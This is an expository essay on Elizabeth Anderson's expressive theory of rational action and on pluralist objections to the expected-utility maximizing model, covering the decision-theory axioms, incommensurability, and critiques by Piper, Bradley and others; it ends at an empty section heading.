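# Expressive and pluralist theories of rational choice and the maximizing model

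## The maximizing model of rational choice

Expressive and pluralist theories of rational choice are philosophical accounts of what makes an action reasonable. They arose in opposition to the standard model in economics and decision theory, in which a rational agent ranks the available options from worst to best and chooses one of the highest-ranked. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that people properly value different goods in different ways (they love some, respect others and merely use others) and that an act is rational when it expresses attitudes that fit the goods involved. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argue that for some pairs of options, neither is better but the two are not equally good.

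Expressive and pluralist theories oppose the maximizing model. On this model, choosing rationally means taking an option that ranks at least as high as every other on one complete scale of preference or utility. The ranking can reflect love of one's children or devotion to a cause as easily as greed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the common misconception that utility means self-interest to the selfish preferences that economists often put into their models. The maximizing model does, however, require the ranking to have a certain structure, which a few axioms capture.

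### Preferences and the first two axioms

In this theory, a preference is a comparison between two options. An agent weakly prefers A to B (A ≿ B) when they find A at least as choiceworthy as B. They strictly prefer A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, and are indifferent between them (A ~ B) when A ≿ B and B ≿ A.

In the remaining case, neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds. The completeness axiom excludes this case by requiring that, of any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A gap in an agent's preferences is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option, but only an indifferent agent regards the two as tied. Much of the dispute over the maximizing model depends on this difference.

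Transitivity is the axiom that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Its best-known defence is the money pump. Suppose someone who owns A finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to hand over C plus a dollar to get A back. She ends up with A and one dollar less, though each trade accorded with her preferences. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity may fail across very different options because the feature that matters may change from pair to pair. For example, speed may matter when comparing cars A and B, safety for B and C, and beauty for A and C. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. He thinks that if the comparison changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the option should include that change.

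When both axioms hold over a finite set of options, the options can be ranked, with ties allowed, and given numbers that reflect their rank. The result extends to countable sets, whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. In *Ordinal measurement*, Fishburn sketches a construction that lists the groups of tied options in any order and assigns them, in that order, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The utility of an option is the sum of the weights of all groups ranked below it, so a higher-ranked option gets a larger number. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that they represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

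### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal numbers don't help much when outcomes are uncertain, because averaging them makes no sense. To get numbers that an agent can average, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 studied preferences over lotteries, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had done in 1926, and added two axioms. A lottery here is any option that yields outcomes with known probabilities.

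Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that includes it. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, though when they first hear of continuity they often object that they would accept no chance of death for $10.

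Independence is the condition that, for any C and any probability p above zero, the agent weakly prefers A to B (A ≿ B) exactly when they weakly prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". Both lotteries give C with the same probability, so C should not affect the comparison.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

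EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose a traveller prefers a week in the mountains (A) to a week on the coast (B), and the coast to a week at home (C). If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, we can find u(B) by varying the chance of the mountains in a lottery between mountains and home until she is indifferent between the lottery and the coast for certain. If she is indifferent when that chance is 0.6, then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

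That one number determines her choices between options she has never considered. Gamble G gives the coast with probability 0.7 and home with probability 0.3. Gamble H gives the mountains with probability 0.45 and home with probability 0.55.

EU(G) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

EU(H) = 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45

She should prefer H, even though it is much more likely to leave her at home. This follows from the axioms without any mention of utility. Independence lets her replace the coast in G with the lottery she finds equally good. G then amounts to a 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of the mountains and otherwise home. H offers the same two outcomes with a higher chance of the mountains, which she prefers.

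The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, the mountains get 30, the coast 26 and home 20. G now scores 24.2 and H 24.5, so H still ranks higher, and the coast is still three fifths of the way from home to the mountains. The theorem fixes u only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units. We can therefore compare intervals between utilities, but their ratios have no meaning, so we cannot infer from 30 and 20 that the mountains are one and a half times as good as staying at home. Other changes to u may not preserve the ranking of gambles, even if they preserve the order of the outcomes. Taking the square root of 1, 0.6 and 0 keeps the three holidays in order, but it raises the coast to about 0.77 and G to about 0.54, which reverses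 the ranking of G and H.

The number 0.6 reflects which risks the traveller would take for which prizes, not an amount of pleasure, so it does not separate how good she thinks the coast is from how she feels about taking chances. It also cannot be used to compare people. A second traveller might have the same preferences, and so the same utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, but find all three weeks mildly dull, while the first loves the mountains and is miserable at home.

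In this construction, utility is a numerical representation of preference. H gets the higher number because the traveller's preferences, if they satisfy the axioms, commit her to preferring it, not because H contains more utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are not given. From preferences that satisfy his longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs.

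### Three uses of one ranking

Economists and philosophers use this apparatus in at least three ways: to describe how people choose, to state what rationality requires of them, and to measure how well their lives go. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, complained in "Rational Fools" (1977) that a single ordering has to represent at once a person's interests and welfare, his idea of what should be done, and his actual behaviour. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

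The model has well-documented failures as a description of how people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* surveys them, along with the alternatives that psychologists and economists have proposed. The French economist Maurice Allais identified the most famous failure. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They also choose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise, and many take the chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse.

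That finding does not refute the model as a standard of rationality if the people who choose this way are making a mistake. Whether they are is disputed, since many think it sensible to give extra weight to a sure thing. Counting how many people choose this way could not settle the dispute.

A utility function measures a person's welfare only on the further premise that he prefers whatever is better for himself. A father may rank taking the night shift first because it lets his daughter stay at university, while knowing that it makes his own life worse. His utility function still gives the night shift the highest number. Adding up the welfare of several people also requires comparisons between persons, which the theorem does not provide.

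How strong a claim completeness is depends on what "preference" means. If preference is just choice behaviour, as in the "revealed preference" approach in economics, completeness is almost trivial, because a person who must choose will choose something. But it is a substantial claim if preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, as most philosophers take it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. An agent might have no view about which is better, without thinking they are equally good. An economist who points out that people always end up doing one thing or another has therefore defended completeness only as a claim about behaviour.

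### What the axioms leave open

The four axioms constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their objects, so A, B and C can stand for any outcomes. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms and we reverse every preference, so that whatever she liked best she now likes least, the new preferences are still complete, transitive, continuous and independent, with −u as their utility function. Someone who wants strangers rescued from drowning and someone who wants them to drown can therefore be equally rational by the standard of the axioms.

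Decision theorists mostly accept that their account of rationality is minimal, and leave it to others to say which desires are sensible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider this a serious limitation, because people usually have reasons for their preferences and the theory cannot represent those reasons. They criticize treating a person's utility or reward function as a full account of what an AI system should respect, but the point applies more generally. Two people may both rank visiting a sick friend above going to a concert, one out of affection and the other in the hope of an inheritance, and their rankings would not show the difference.

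The axioms also leave open how finely to describe the options. If "winning nothing" and "winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400" count as different outcomes, the choices in Allais's example no longer conflict with independence. A defender of the model can use that freedom to accommodate almost any behaviour, but risks leaving nothing that counts as irrational.

### Optimal and maximal options

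In the maximizing model, a rational agent must choose an optimal option, one at least as good as every available alternative. A weaker requirement is to choose a maximal option, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no available alternative to it. Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoned choice requires only a maximal option.

His example concerns a man named Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can save the city (x), save the people (y), or let both attacks go ahead (z). He judges both x and y better than z, but after as much reflection as he can manage, he finds neither x nor y at least as good as the other. Both are therefore maximal, since no available option is better than either of them, but neither is optimal, because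 neither is at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still rule out z, and he has reason to choose x or y.

Completeness makes maximality and optimality coincide. If x is maximal, no alternative y is strictly preferred to it, so by completeness x is at least as good as every y and is therefore optimal. Transitivity rules out cycles of strict preference, which can leave an agent with no maximal option. An agent who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has complete preferences over the three but no maximal option, and so no optimal one.

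Sen calls the choice of a maximal option "maximization", as in the title of his article "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), so Ashraf maximizes in Sen's sense whichever attack he stops. The maximizing model is more demanding, since it presupposes a complete scale with an optimal option at the top. Sen also distinguishes cases like Ashraf's from what he calls "non-commensurability", by which he means only that two things have no common unit of measurement. He points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, though no unit measures both. Philosophers more often call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, and Ashraf's two options are incommensurable for him in that sense.

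### A complete ranking that no utility function represents

Ashraf's ranking has no utility function because it has a gap. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so assigning numbers to his options would impose a comparison that he does not make. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some rankings without gaps also have no utility function.

His counterexample is the lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Each option is a pair of real numbers (r, s), its scores on two criteria. The option with the higher r wins, and s decides only when the values of r are equal. Any two pairs are comparable and the ordering is transitive, but no assignment of real numbers to the pairs reproduces it, for a reason that Fishburn gives only briefly. Suppose there were such a function u. For each r, the pair (r, 1) beats (r, 0), so there is an interval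 of numbers between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1). When r is less than r′, the pair (r′, 0) beats (r, 1), so the interval for r′ lies wholly above the interval for r. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction), and because the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not.

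The failure arises because the scores can take any real value, and giving one score priority is not enough to cause it. If both scores are whole numbers from zero upwards, the function r + s/(s + 1) represents the lexicographic ordering, because the second term never reaches 1. When the scores can be any real numbers, the ordering can still be represented by utilities that are not real numbers. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, assigns each pair the value r + εs, where ε is an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction, so no increase in s can make up for a shortfall in r. The standard theory excludes such orderings through a continuity-type condition, often called Archimedean, which *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists with completeness and transitivity among the classical requirements for a single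 real-valued utility function.

The problem returns with lotteries, even when there are few options. Consider an agent who gives survival absolute priority over money. She prefers surviving with $10 to surviving with nothing, and surviving with nothing to death. A gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes is worse for her than the middle one if it carries any chance of death, and better if it carries none, so no such gamble is exactly as good as the middle outcome. Her preferences therefore violate continuity, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them.

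Yet a person with lexicographic preferences still ranks all options in one complete ordering and can choose the highest. She fits the maximizing model, though she lacks the real-valued utility function that the theorem provides. An argument that some goods have absolute priority over others therefore counts against continuity and real-valued utility, but not against the general idea of ranking options and choosing the highest.

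### Where pluralists attack

One objection to the maximizing model is that it puts all goods on a single scale. Pluralists hold that friendship, knowledge, beauty and comfort are good in different ways and don't share a common property that each has in some amount. This does not by itself refute the model, which needs an overall ranking of options but not a common property. Decision analysts routinely score options on several criteria and combine the scores into one ranking. Pluralists have to show that there is something wrong with combining the scores, for instance that a person cannot properly value some goods while treating them as exchangeable for others.

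Completeness is the second point of attack. Some authors call two things incommensurable when people can rank them but cannot measure by how much one is better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* records. Others, including Raz, reserve the word for things that people cannot even rank. Only an inability to rank threatens completeness, and even then the standard theory has a defense. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in asking only that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. Some represent such an agent by a set of utility functions instead of just one.

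The third and last attack is on the assumption that value is something to promote. Expected utility theory ranks acts only by the probabilities and utilities of their outcomes, so valuing something means favouring the outcomes that contain it. But a person who will not lie to a friend may see her refusal as a way of respecting the friend, not as a means of reducing the number of lies in the world. Defenders reply that the description of the outcome can include the lie, and that she can give it as much weight as she likes. This reply is harder to sustain for absolute prohibitions. If avoiding the killing of an innocent person takes lexicographic priority over everything else, the risk of killing someone would decide nearly every choice, because very many ordinary acts carry a minute risk of doing so. Anderson takes this attack furthest, with a theory on which valuing a person or a thing is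 taking up a set of attitudes towards it, of which wanting more of it is at most one.

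## Anderson's theory of value

In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, first published in 1993, Anderson (1995) defines valuing something as having a complex of positive attitudes toward it. Anderson's example is parents who love their children. They are usually happy when their children succeed and alarmed when their children are hurt. They notice what their children need, take their welfare seriously when making decisions, and want to act in ways that show they care. Valuing thus involves perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct, and each way of valuing has its own standards for all five. In *Making Sense of Value*, a critical discussion of the book, Piper (1996) points out that parents who were proud of their children's achievements but felt only regret when their children were in danger would not really value their children.

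Two people visit a sick friend, one out of affection and the other in hope of an inheritance. They rank their options the same way, but on Anderson's account they value the friend differently. They would notice different things at the bedside and feel differently if the friend recovered.

Anderson distinguishes valuing something from judging it to be valuable. She describes someone who laughs at a racist joke and is then embarrassed, because she thinks the joke did not merit laughter. Someone else may judge a joke to be funny but be too depressed to laugh. Anderson concludes that to judge something good is to judge that people properly value it, meaning that it is rational, or makes sense, to value it. She calls this a rational attitude theory of value. It develops an idea of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that a thing is good if and only if it is correct to love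 it. Anderson interprets correctness as rationality and replaces Brentano's single attitude of love with many attitudes.

Anderson's theory lets us criticize what people want as well as how their wants fit together. The axioms of expected utility give us no grounds to criticize someone who wants strangers to drown, but Anderson's theory does if it makes no sense to value a stranger's death.

### How goods differ in kind

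Anderson calls love, respect and admiration modes of valuation, and they have different conditions. Admiration depends on merit, since people don't admire athletes or musicians who lack dedication and skill, but parental love does not. Parents may rave about their baby having her father's eyes, but they don't think the eyes merit raving from anyone else, or that they would love her less without them. They adore such things about her because they already love her.

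Goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. An audience owes a bad violinist respect but not admiration. Honour depends heavily on public gestures, such as applause or a title. People value a tool by using it for their own purposes, and someone who merely uses a hammer has no reason to mind if another person swaps it for an equally good one. A parent who felt that way about a child would be valuing the child in the wrong way, rather than loving the child a little less than other parents do.

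Anderson distinguishes this claim about attitudes from the more familiar claim that things are good by many different standards, such as being tasty, honest or informative. She thinks the plurality of attitudes explains the plurality of standards. Most things that sensibly delight people don't merit respect, so people need different standards to tell when each response is appropriate.

Some monists hold that all goods are proper objects of one attitude, such as desire, and others that everything good is good because of one property, such as being pleasant. Anderson objects that people understand their own responses through concepts like "trustworthy" and "hilarious", and that if they understood themselves in a monist's terms, they would be left with little more than being for or against things. That is a good reason not to live by monism, but a hedonist could keep the ordinary vocabulary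 for daily life and still claim that pleasure explains why the things it describes are good. Anderson separately argues that some goods are incommensurable, using the plurality of attitudes as one premise.

### Ideals

People take up these attitudes together, guided by what Anderson calls ideals, which are their conceptions of the kind of person they ought to be. An ideal includes ways of caring about many things. A connoisseur of art is supposed to notice subtle qualities in a painting and to be appalled when someone damages a great work. A union activist is supposed to feel an injury to a fellow worker as an injury to all. Anderson can call something an ideal without endorsing it, and her examples include the ideal of a racially pure community.

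People also judge themselves by their ideals. Anderson imagines a man called Max who discovers that he is absorbed in his good looks. He despises himself for it because this way of valuing his looks doesn't fit the person he thinks he should be.

Ideals explain a difference between desires that is not a difference in strength. Suppose a woman's wish to linger on the telephone keeps her from getting on with her evening. She could try to get rid of the wish or decide to take her evenings more slowly, and neither choice would reflect badly on her. But if she lacked the desire to stand up for her beliefs, she would think herself base. Anderson says that people value ends like physical comfort weakly and ends like integrity strongly. People can value comfort weakly in this sense even if they crave it intensely, because they still regard it as optional. A utility function could give integrity a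 very large weight, but that weight would not represent the shame the woman would feel if she did not care about it.

No one can live by every worthwhile ideal, because some require incompatible virtues or projects. Anderson therefore distinguishes what is valuable, which anyone could rationally value in the right circumstances, from what is important to a particular person. For example, a man's daughter and his business partner have reason to take different attitudes toward him. The theory allows rational people to care about different things and to rank their options differently.

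### The ugly bracelet and the value of outcomes

Suppose a woman cherishes an ugly, useless bracelet that a friend gave her. Cherishing it makes sense because it makes sense for her to value the friend. If the two became enemies, it would make sense to stop cherishing it. Anderson calls such value extrinsic. A thing has intrinsic value if it makes sense to value it whether or not it makes sense to value anything else in particular.

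It does not follow that the bracelet is only a means to something. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a dress that people may value for its own sake, but only because it belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is merely a means to an indirect connection with her. That objection is hard to believe in the case of the bracelet, because the owner cherishes this particular bracelet and a prettier one from a shop would not replace it.

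Anderson thinks that most states of affairs resemble the bracelet. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, such as a friend's being in good health or a country's having a high literacy rate. *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value* (Bradley, 2006) quotes her argument that something has intrinsic value only if it is the immediate object of a rational attitude of valuing. She adds that the basic attitudes of this kind, such as love, respect and affection, are directed at persons, animals and things, not facts. A man loves his sister, for example, not the fact that she exists. So states of affairs have no intrinsic value unless they too are immediate objects of such attitudes. For the most part, it makes sense to value them only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things they involve, such as the people who learn to read in a country with a high literacy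 rate.

If she is right, a theory that tells people to bring about the best outcomes starts from things whose value is derivative. It also misses what some attitudes require. In a later passage that Bradley quotes, Anderson writes that respect for humanity does not require people to bring more humans into existence. Adding another person does not increase the value that calls for respect, so this value isn't a quantity to maximize.

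The argument has several critics. One is the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who wrote about the book in the journal *Ethics* in 1996, in an exchange that included Piper's article and a reply by Anderson. Bradley tests the argument on three states of affairs:

- Jane is mildly happy for ten seconds.
- Jane is extremely happy for ten years.
- Jane is extremely unhappy for ten years.

Jane's ten happy years are clearly better than her ten happy seconds, and her ten unhappy years are not good at all. Yet Jane is equally a part of all three states. Bradley asks what could explain the difference if each state got its value from Jane's.

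Bradley concludes that philosophers use "intrinsic value" for two things. In the tradition of G. E. Moore, it belongs to states of affairs, comes in degrees and makes the world better. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, it belongs to people and perhaps to animals and objects, and it calls for respect. Jane has the Kantian kind and her happiness has the Moorean kind, and neither gets its value from the other. Bradley thinks Anderson needs both, because she criticizes Moore for overlooking goods such as meaningful work, athletic achievement, justice and freedom, none of which is a person, an animal or a physical object.

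The Jane cases are less damaging to Anderson's theory if the value of a state of affairs depends on a person without being a share of that person's value. Someone who loves Jane wants her to be happy, prefers ten years of her happiness to ten seconds of it, and dreads her being miserable for ten years. Love for Jane makes sense of all three responses and explains why they differ. This reply fits Anderson's wording, which concerns when it makes sense to value something, not how much value passes from one thing to another.

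But this reply involves conceding that love for Jane gives people a ranking of outcomes, with the ten happy years at the top. A defender of the maximizing model could agree that outcomes matter only because people do, and still recommend the highest-ranked outcome. To resist that, Anderson has to show that caring about Jane gives people reasons to act that no ranking of outcomes captures. She tries to show this with her expressive theory of rational action.

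### Shared norms

In Anderson's view, people cannot value things in these different ways on their own. She gives the example of honour. To honour someone, a person has to do what others recognize as honouring, such as applauding or showing deference. If no gestures had that meaning, nobody could honour anyone. She argues that the same holds for valuing in general, because attitudes have meanings and meanings are public. A person can therefore value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for expressing that kind of valuation.

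Piper accepts this about honouring but denies that it extends to other attitudes. Honouring is a public performance, and in that respect it is more like promising than admiring. People can admire or love someone and hide it, and part of growing up is learning to keep such reactions private. They can also express their feelings badly. Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to an expensive candlelit dinner and gives her a small box that looks as if it holds a ring but contains a ceramic pin with a clown's face. He may have meant that he was offering himself to her, clown that he is, or that he loved her sense of fun. He failed to convey whatever he meant, but that does not show that he didn't value her.

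The requirement also makes it hard to explain new ways of expressing an attitude, because the first person to use one would not be following a shared norm. Anderson allows that a society may lack the norms its members need to express attitudes they endorse on reflection, and says the rational response is to invent them. Piper answers that the attitudes must then exist before the norms do, so people can have the attitudes without conforming to shared norms.

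That seems to refute the requirement as Anderson states it, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that people learn to tell love from admiration or respect by growing up among others who express them differently. Even the clown pin example depends on shared norms, since the woman is shocked only because a small box at a candlelit dinner usually means a ring. The weaker claim is enough for Anderson's pluralism. A man who hides his love still has an attitude distinct from respect, because he would express it through different acts if he stopped hiding it.

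### Exchanging reasons

Anderson holds that people find out whether a valuation makes sense by exchanging reasons for it, with the aim of reaching a common point of view from which others could come to share the valuation and endorse it on reflection. Suppose a visitor asks why anyone would keep such an ugly bracelet. The owner says her closest friend gave it to her, and the visitor, who has never met the friend, can see why she treasures it. If the owner added that she now loathes the friend, she would need to give another reason.

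Anderson holds that a valuation is justified if people would endorse it in a conversation that follows certain norms, which Piper lists. The participants admit that their actual attitudes may never fully match the rational ones, and they give one another equal authority to criticize and propose. They exclude nobody who is competent to take part. They apply reasons consistently to their own and others' proposals, and they work toward agreement from reasons that they all accept. They also need methods for introducing new considerations as reasons and for criticizing old ones. The procedure can start only where the parties already agree to some extent about what counts for or against an attitude.

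Piper's second objection is that "makes sense" has two meanings in the book. In some passages an attitude makes sense if people can understand why someone has it, as when Anderson writes that a bedroom's cosiness makes sense of feeling snug there. In others it makes sense if the balance of reasons supports it, as when she writes that it would make sense to stop cherishing the bracelet once the friends were enemies. An attitude can make sense in the first way but not the second. For example, an envious man's hatred of a successful colleague may be easy to understand and still have no good reason behind it.

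The ambiguity matters because Anderson argues that a person can make sense of her own attitudes only from a point of view that others can share. If making sense of an attitude just means understanding it, the idea that meanings are public gives the claim some support, but it doesn't follow that others must endorse the attitude. Anderson tries to connect understanding with endorsement by arguing that norms about an attitude's proper objects are part of what the attitude is, so that interpreting it involves evaluating it. This argument only partly connects them. To recognize a feeling as admiration, one has to know that admiration is for people with merit, but one can know that without knowing whether the person admired has any.

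Piper also doubts Anderson's claim that understanding oneself requires endorsing or reforming one's attitudes. People understand many faults that they cannot correct, and Piper remarks that most people can't even keep to a low-cholesterol diet. Anderson's own example of Max supports this objection, since Max understands his vanity well enough to despise it.

Piper argues that an attitude can be rational even if nobody else endorses it. Piper's example is a man who is an outsider in the culture he grew up in, the one he lives in and the one he commutes to. All three have rejected and punished him, and he trusts nobody in any of them. He values solitude, silence and the confrontation with his own mortality. He counts the isolation of a way of life in its favour, while everyone else counts it against, so they share too little to exchange reasons. Piper still thinks his values are rational, because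 he can explain them by his experiences and cite them as reasons for what he does, and because they are coherent. Someone like him may also be best placed to see what is wrong with a community's values. Piper adds in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that values based on conformity can draw a community further into corrupt habits.

Anderson can partly answer this objection. Her test concerns what people would endorse if they followed the norms, not what the man's actual neighbours think of him, and neighbours who cannot take in unfamiliar reasons are not following the norms. She also distinguishes what is valuable from what is important to a particular person. The neighbours could agree that solitude makes sense for someone with his history without wanting it for themselves. Piper similarly writes that others would have to recognize the integrity of his perspective. But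 the more the test depends on an imagined conversation, the harder it is to know its result.

Piper's three conditions are easier to apply, but they exclude very little. A man whose experiences had taught him to enjoy cruelty could explain his taste, act on it and be coherent. Piper accepts that values can meet the conditions and still be morally unacceptable to every community. Anderson's test is meant to be stricter, because it is supposed to identify what is worth valuing. However, *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), a review of her book in the journal *Hypatia*, argues that the test cannot rule out racism as easily as she sometimes implies.

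## Rational action as the expression of attitudes

In Anderson's expressive theory of rational action, an act is rational when it adequately expresses attitudes that it is rational to hold, such as love for another person. Anderson proposed the theory in her 1993 book. *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), which she wrote with the legal scholar Richard Pildes, sets it out step by step, beginning with individual conduct and then extending it to legislatures and courts.

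### What it is to express an attitude

To express a state of mind is to manifest it in words, gestures or deeds. A shrug can express indifference, and a swagger can express cockiness. Anderson and Pildes distinguish three aspects of expression. First, it makes the state of mind real. A father's love for his daughter becomes real when he helps her out of love, and if he never treats her interests as a reason to help her, he does not love her. Second, expression makes the state of mind recognizable, both to the person who has it and to others. Third, people can express a state of mind well or badly. A man in love may show it so clumsily that he drives the woman away.

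Expressing a state of mind differs from being caused by it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep doesn't express excitement. Conversely, musicians can play sad music without feeling sad, and lawmakers can express contempt for black people by taking away their right to vote, even if they feel no contempt and only want to please white voters.

Expressing an attitude also differs from communicating it. To communicate an attitude, a person must intend others to recognize the attitude by recognizing that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, but she isn't trying to communicate it.

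Anderson and Pildes hold that a public standard determines what people's acts express. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may intend only to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours. Even a whole society can misread an act. American businessmen used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Anderson and Pildes argue that the compliments were insulting even before people generally saw them that way, because they broke the norms of professional conduct that men followed among themselves. On this view, an act can have a meaning that a community has not yet recognized, as long as the community could recognize it given its history and other practices.

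### From an attitude to a reason

Loving someone involves perception and emotion as well as conduct, so love can supply reasons to act. Suppose a mother notices her toddler poking a key into an electrical outlet. Because she loves him, she is alarmed, and her alarm makes the danger stand out as an urgent reason to act. She expresses her love by acting on that reason and pulling him away.

Anderson and Pildes build their theory on this last step. They define an expressive norm, or norm for expressing an attitude, as a rule about which considerations someone with that attitude counts, or refuses to count, as reasons for acting. Its basic form is "Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A." Parents who follow the norms of love take their children's needs as reasons for looking after them. In an example of refusal, neighbours who all dislike a man on their street still invite him to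 the block party because they have agreed, for the sake of neighbourliness, that their block association will ignore personal dislikes.

To judge an act, we therefore have to know what the agent did and what goal they did it for. We then ask whether someone with rational attitudes toward the people involved would accept that goal as a reason for that act. The attitude itself must also be rational. Anderson and Pildes think it irrational to befriend an evil person, so a man who expressed such a friendship perfectly would still not be acting rationally.

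### The hospital cases

Anderson and Pildes adapt three cases from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to show why the link between act and goal matters.

| What the person does | Why | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids visiting his mother in hospital | To avoid giving her his contagious illness | Permissible, perhaps required |
| Avoids visiting his mother in hospital | To spare himself unpleasantness | Arguably wrong |
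| Avoids watching television | To spare himself unpleasantness | Permissible |

It is wrong to treat the unpleasantness of a hospital visit as a reason for not visiting one's mother. A son who does so is callous, and someone who cared about her properly would not accept that reason. The type of act cannot explain these verdicts, because the man who fears infecting his mother also stays away. The goal cannot explain them either, because avoiding unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason to leave the television off.

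The cases count against a flat ban on certain types of act, and against judging people by their goals alone. They are weaker evidence against the maximizing model, because someone who ranked outcomes by how well everyone fared could reach all three verdicts without mentioning attitudes. The infectious son protects his mother by staying away, the squeamish son leaves her without company, and nobody suffers when a television stays off.

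To separate the two views, we have to keep the act and its results fixed and change only the reason. Suppose two brothers with flu stay away from the hospital where their mother is a patient. One wants to protect her. The other hasn't thought about infection and wants to avoid a dull afternoon. Their mother fares equally well whatever the reason, and a ranking of outcomes favours staying away for both. On the expressive theory, the second brother acts callously, but it does not follow that he should have visited. Anderson and Pildes say in a footnote that a person who would infect his mother ought to stay away, even though it would be wrong to do so out of callousness.

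A defender of the maximizing model could reply that the second brother chose the right option but has a bad character. For Anderson and Pildes, however, we assess staying at home for the sake of something, never just staying at home. The defender's reply seems adequate if a theory of rational choice only has to pick out an option. But the brother's reason matters if we want to know whether he acted reasonably, since he would have stayed away even if he had been well.

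### Where consequences come in

Anderson and Pildes deny that the theory requires people to produce as much proper expression as possible. They compare expressive norms to rules of grammar. People who speak grammatically are usually trying to order lunch or describe their holiday, not to increase the number of correct sentences. Similarly, a benevolent person aims at other people's good, not at being benevolent.

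Consequences still matter a great deal, because a person who ignored what his acts did to others would fail to care about them. Anderson and Pildes hold that we should pursue consequences that are good for people, as long as our means are compatible with caring about them in the right way. The consequences that count are those that would concern anyone who rationally cared about the people affected.

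The expressive theory reverses the order of deliberation in a rule that ranks outcomes first. Someone following such a rule lists what might happen under each option, ranks the results and chooses an option whose result ranks highest. On the expressive theory, a person's attitudes first determine which considerations count, a step that Anderson discusses in her 1993 book as the framing of decisions. A loving son gives the dullness of an afternoon on the ward no weight as a reason for staying away, rather than comparing it with his mother's comfort and finding that her comfort matters slightly more. He thinks about outcomes when he works out which day she would most like company.

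In *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, the legal scholar Alan Strudler (2001) imagines a judge who could strike down a racial segregation law but fears that the ruling would cause unrest and lead to more undeserved stigma in the long run. The judge asks himself whether to accept some stigma now to prevent more later. Strudler argues that the judge wrongs the people whom the law degrades just by reasoning this way, whatever he decides, because he is willing to sacrifice them for others. That seems too strong, because the people who would suffer later also deserve respect, and a judge who refused to consider them would hardly be respecting them.

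Anderson's book also connects practical reason with the unity of a person over time. On the maximizing model, a person's choices are coherent if her preferences are consistent. On an expressive theory, they can also be coherent because she acts on lasting attitudes, so the past affects what she has reason to do now. Gratitude, for example, is a response to something that has already happened. If a man has visited his mother every Sunday for ten years, missing a week expresses something that it would not if he visited only occasionally.

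Anderson and Pildes's formula for expressive norms mentions only goals, so it does not cover reasons based on facts about the past. Simon Blackburn points out this omission in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm* (2001), but adds that Anderson and Pildes give no argument against extending the theory to such facts. The formula would need only a small change, to "take fact F as a reason for doing A".

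### Expressive harm

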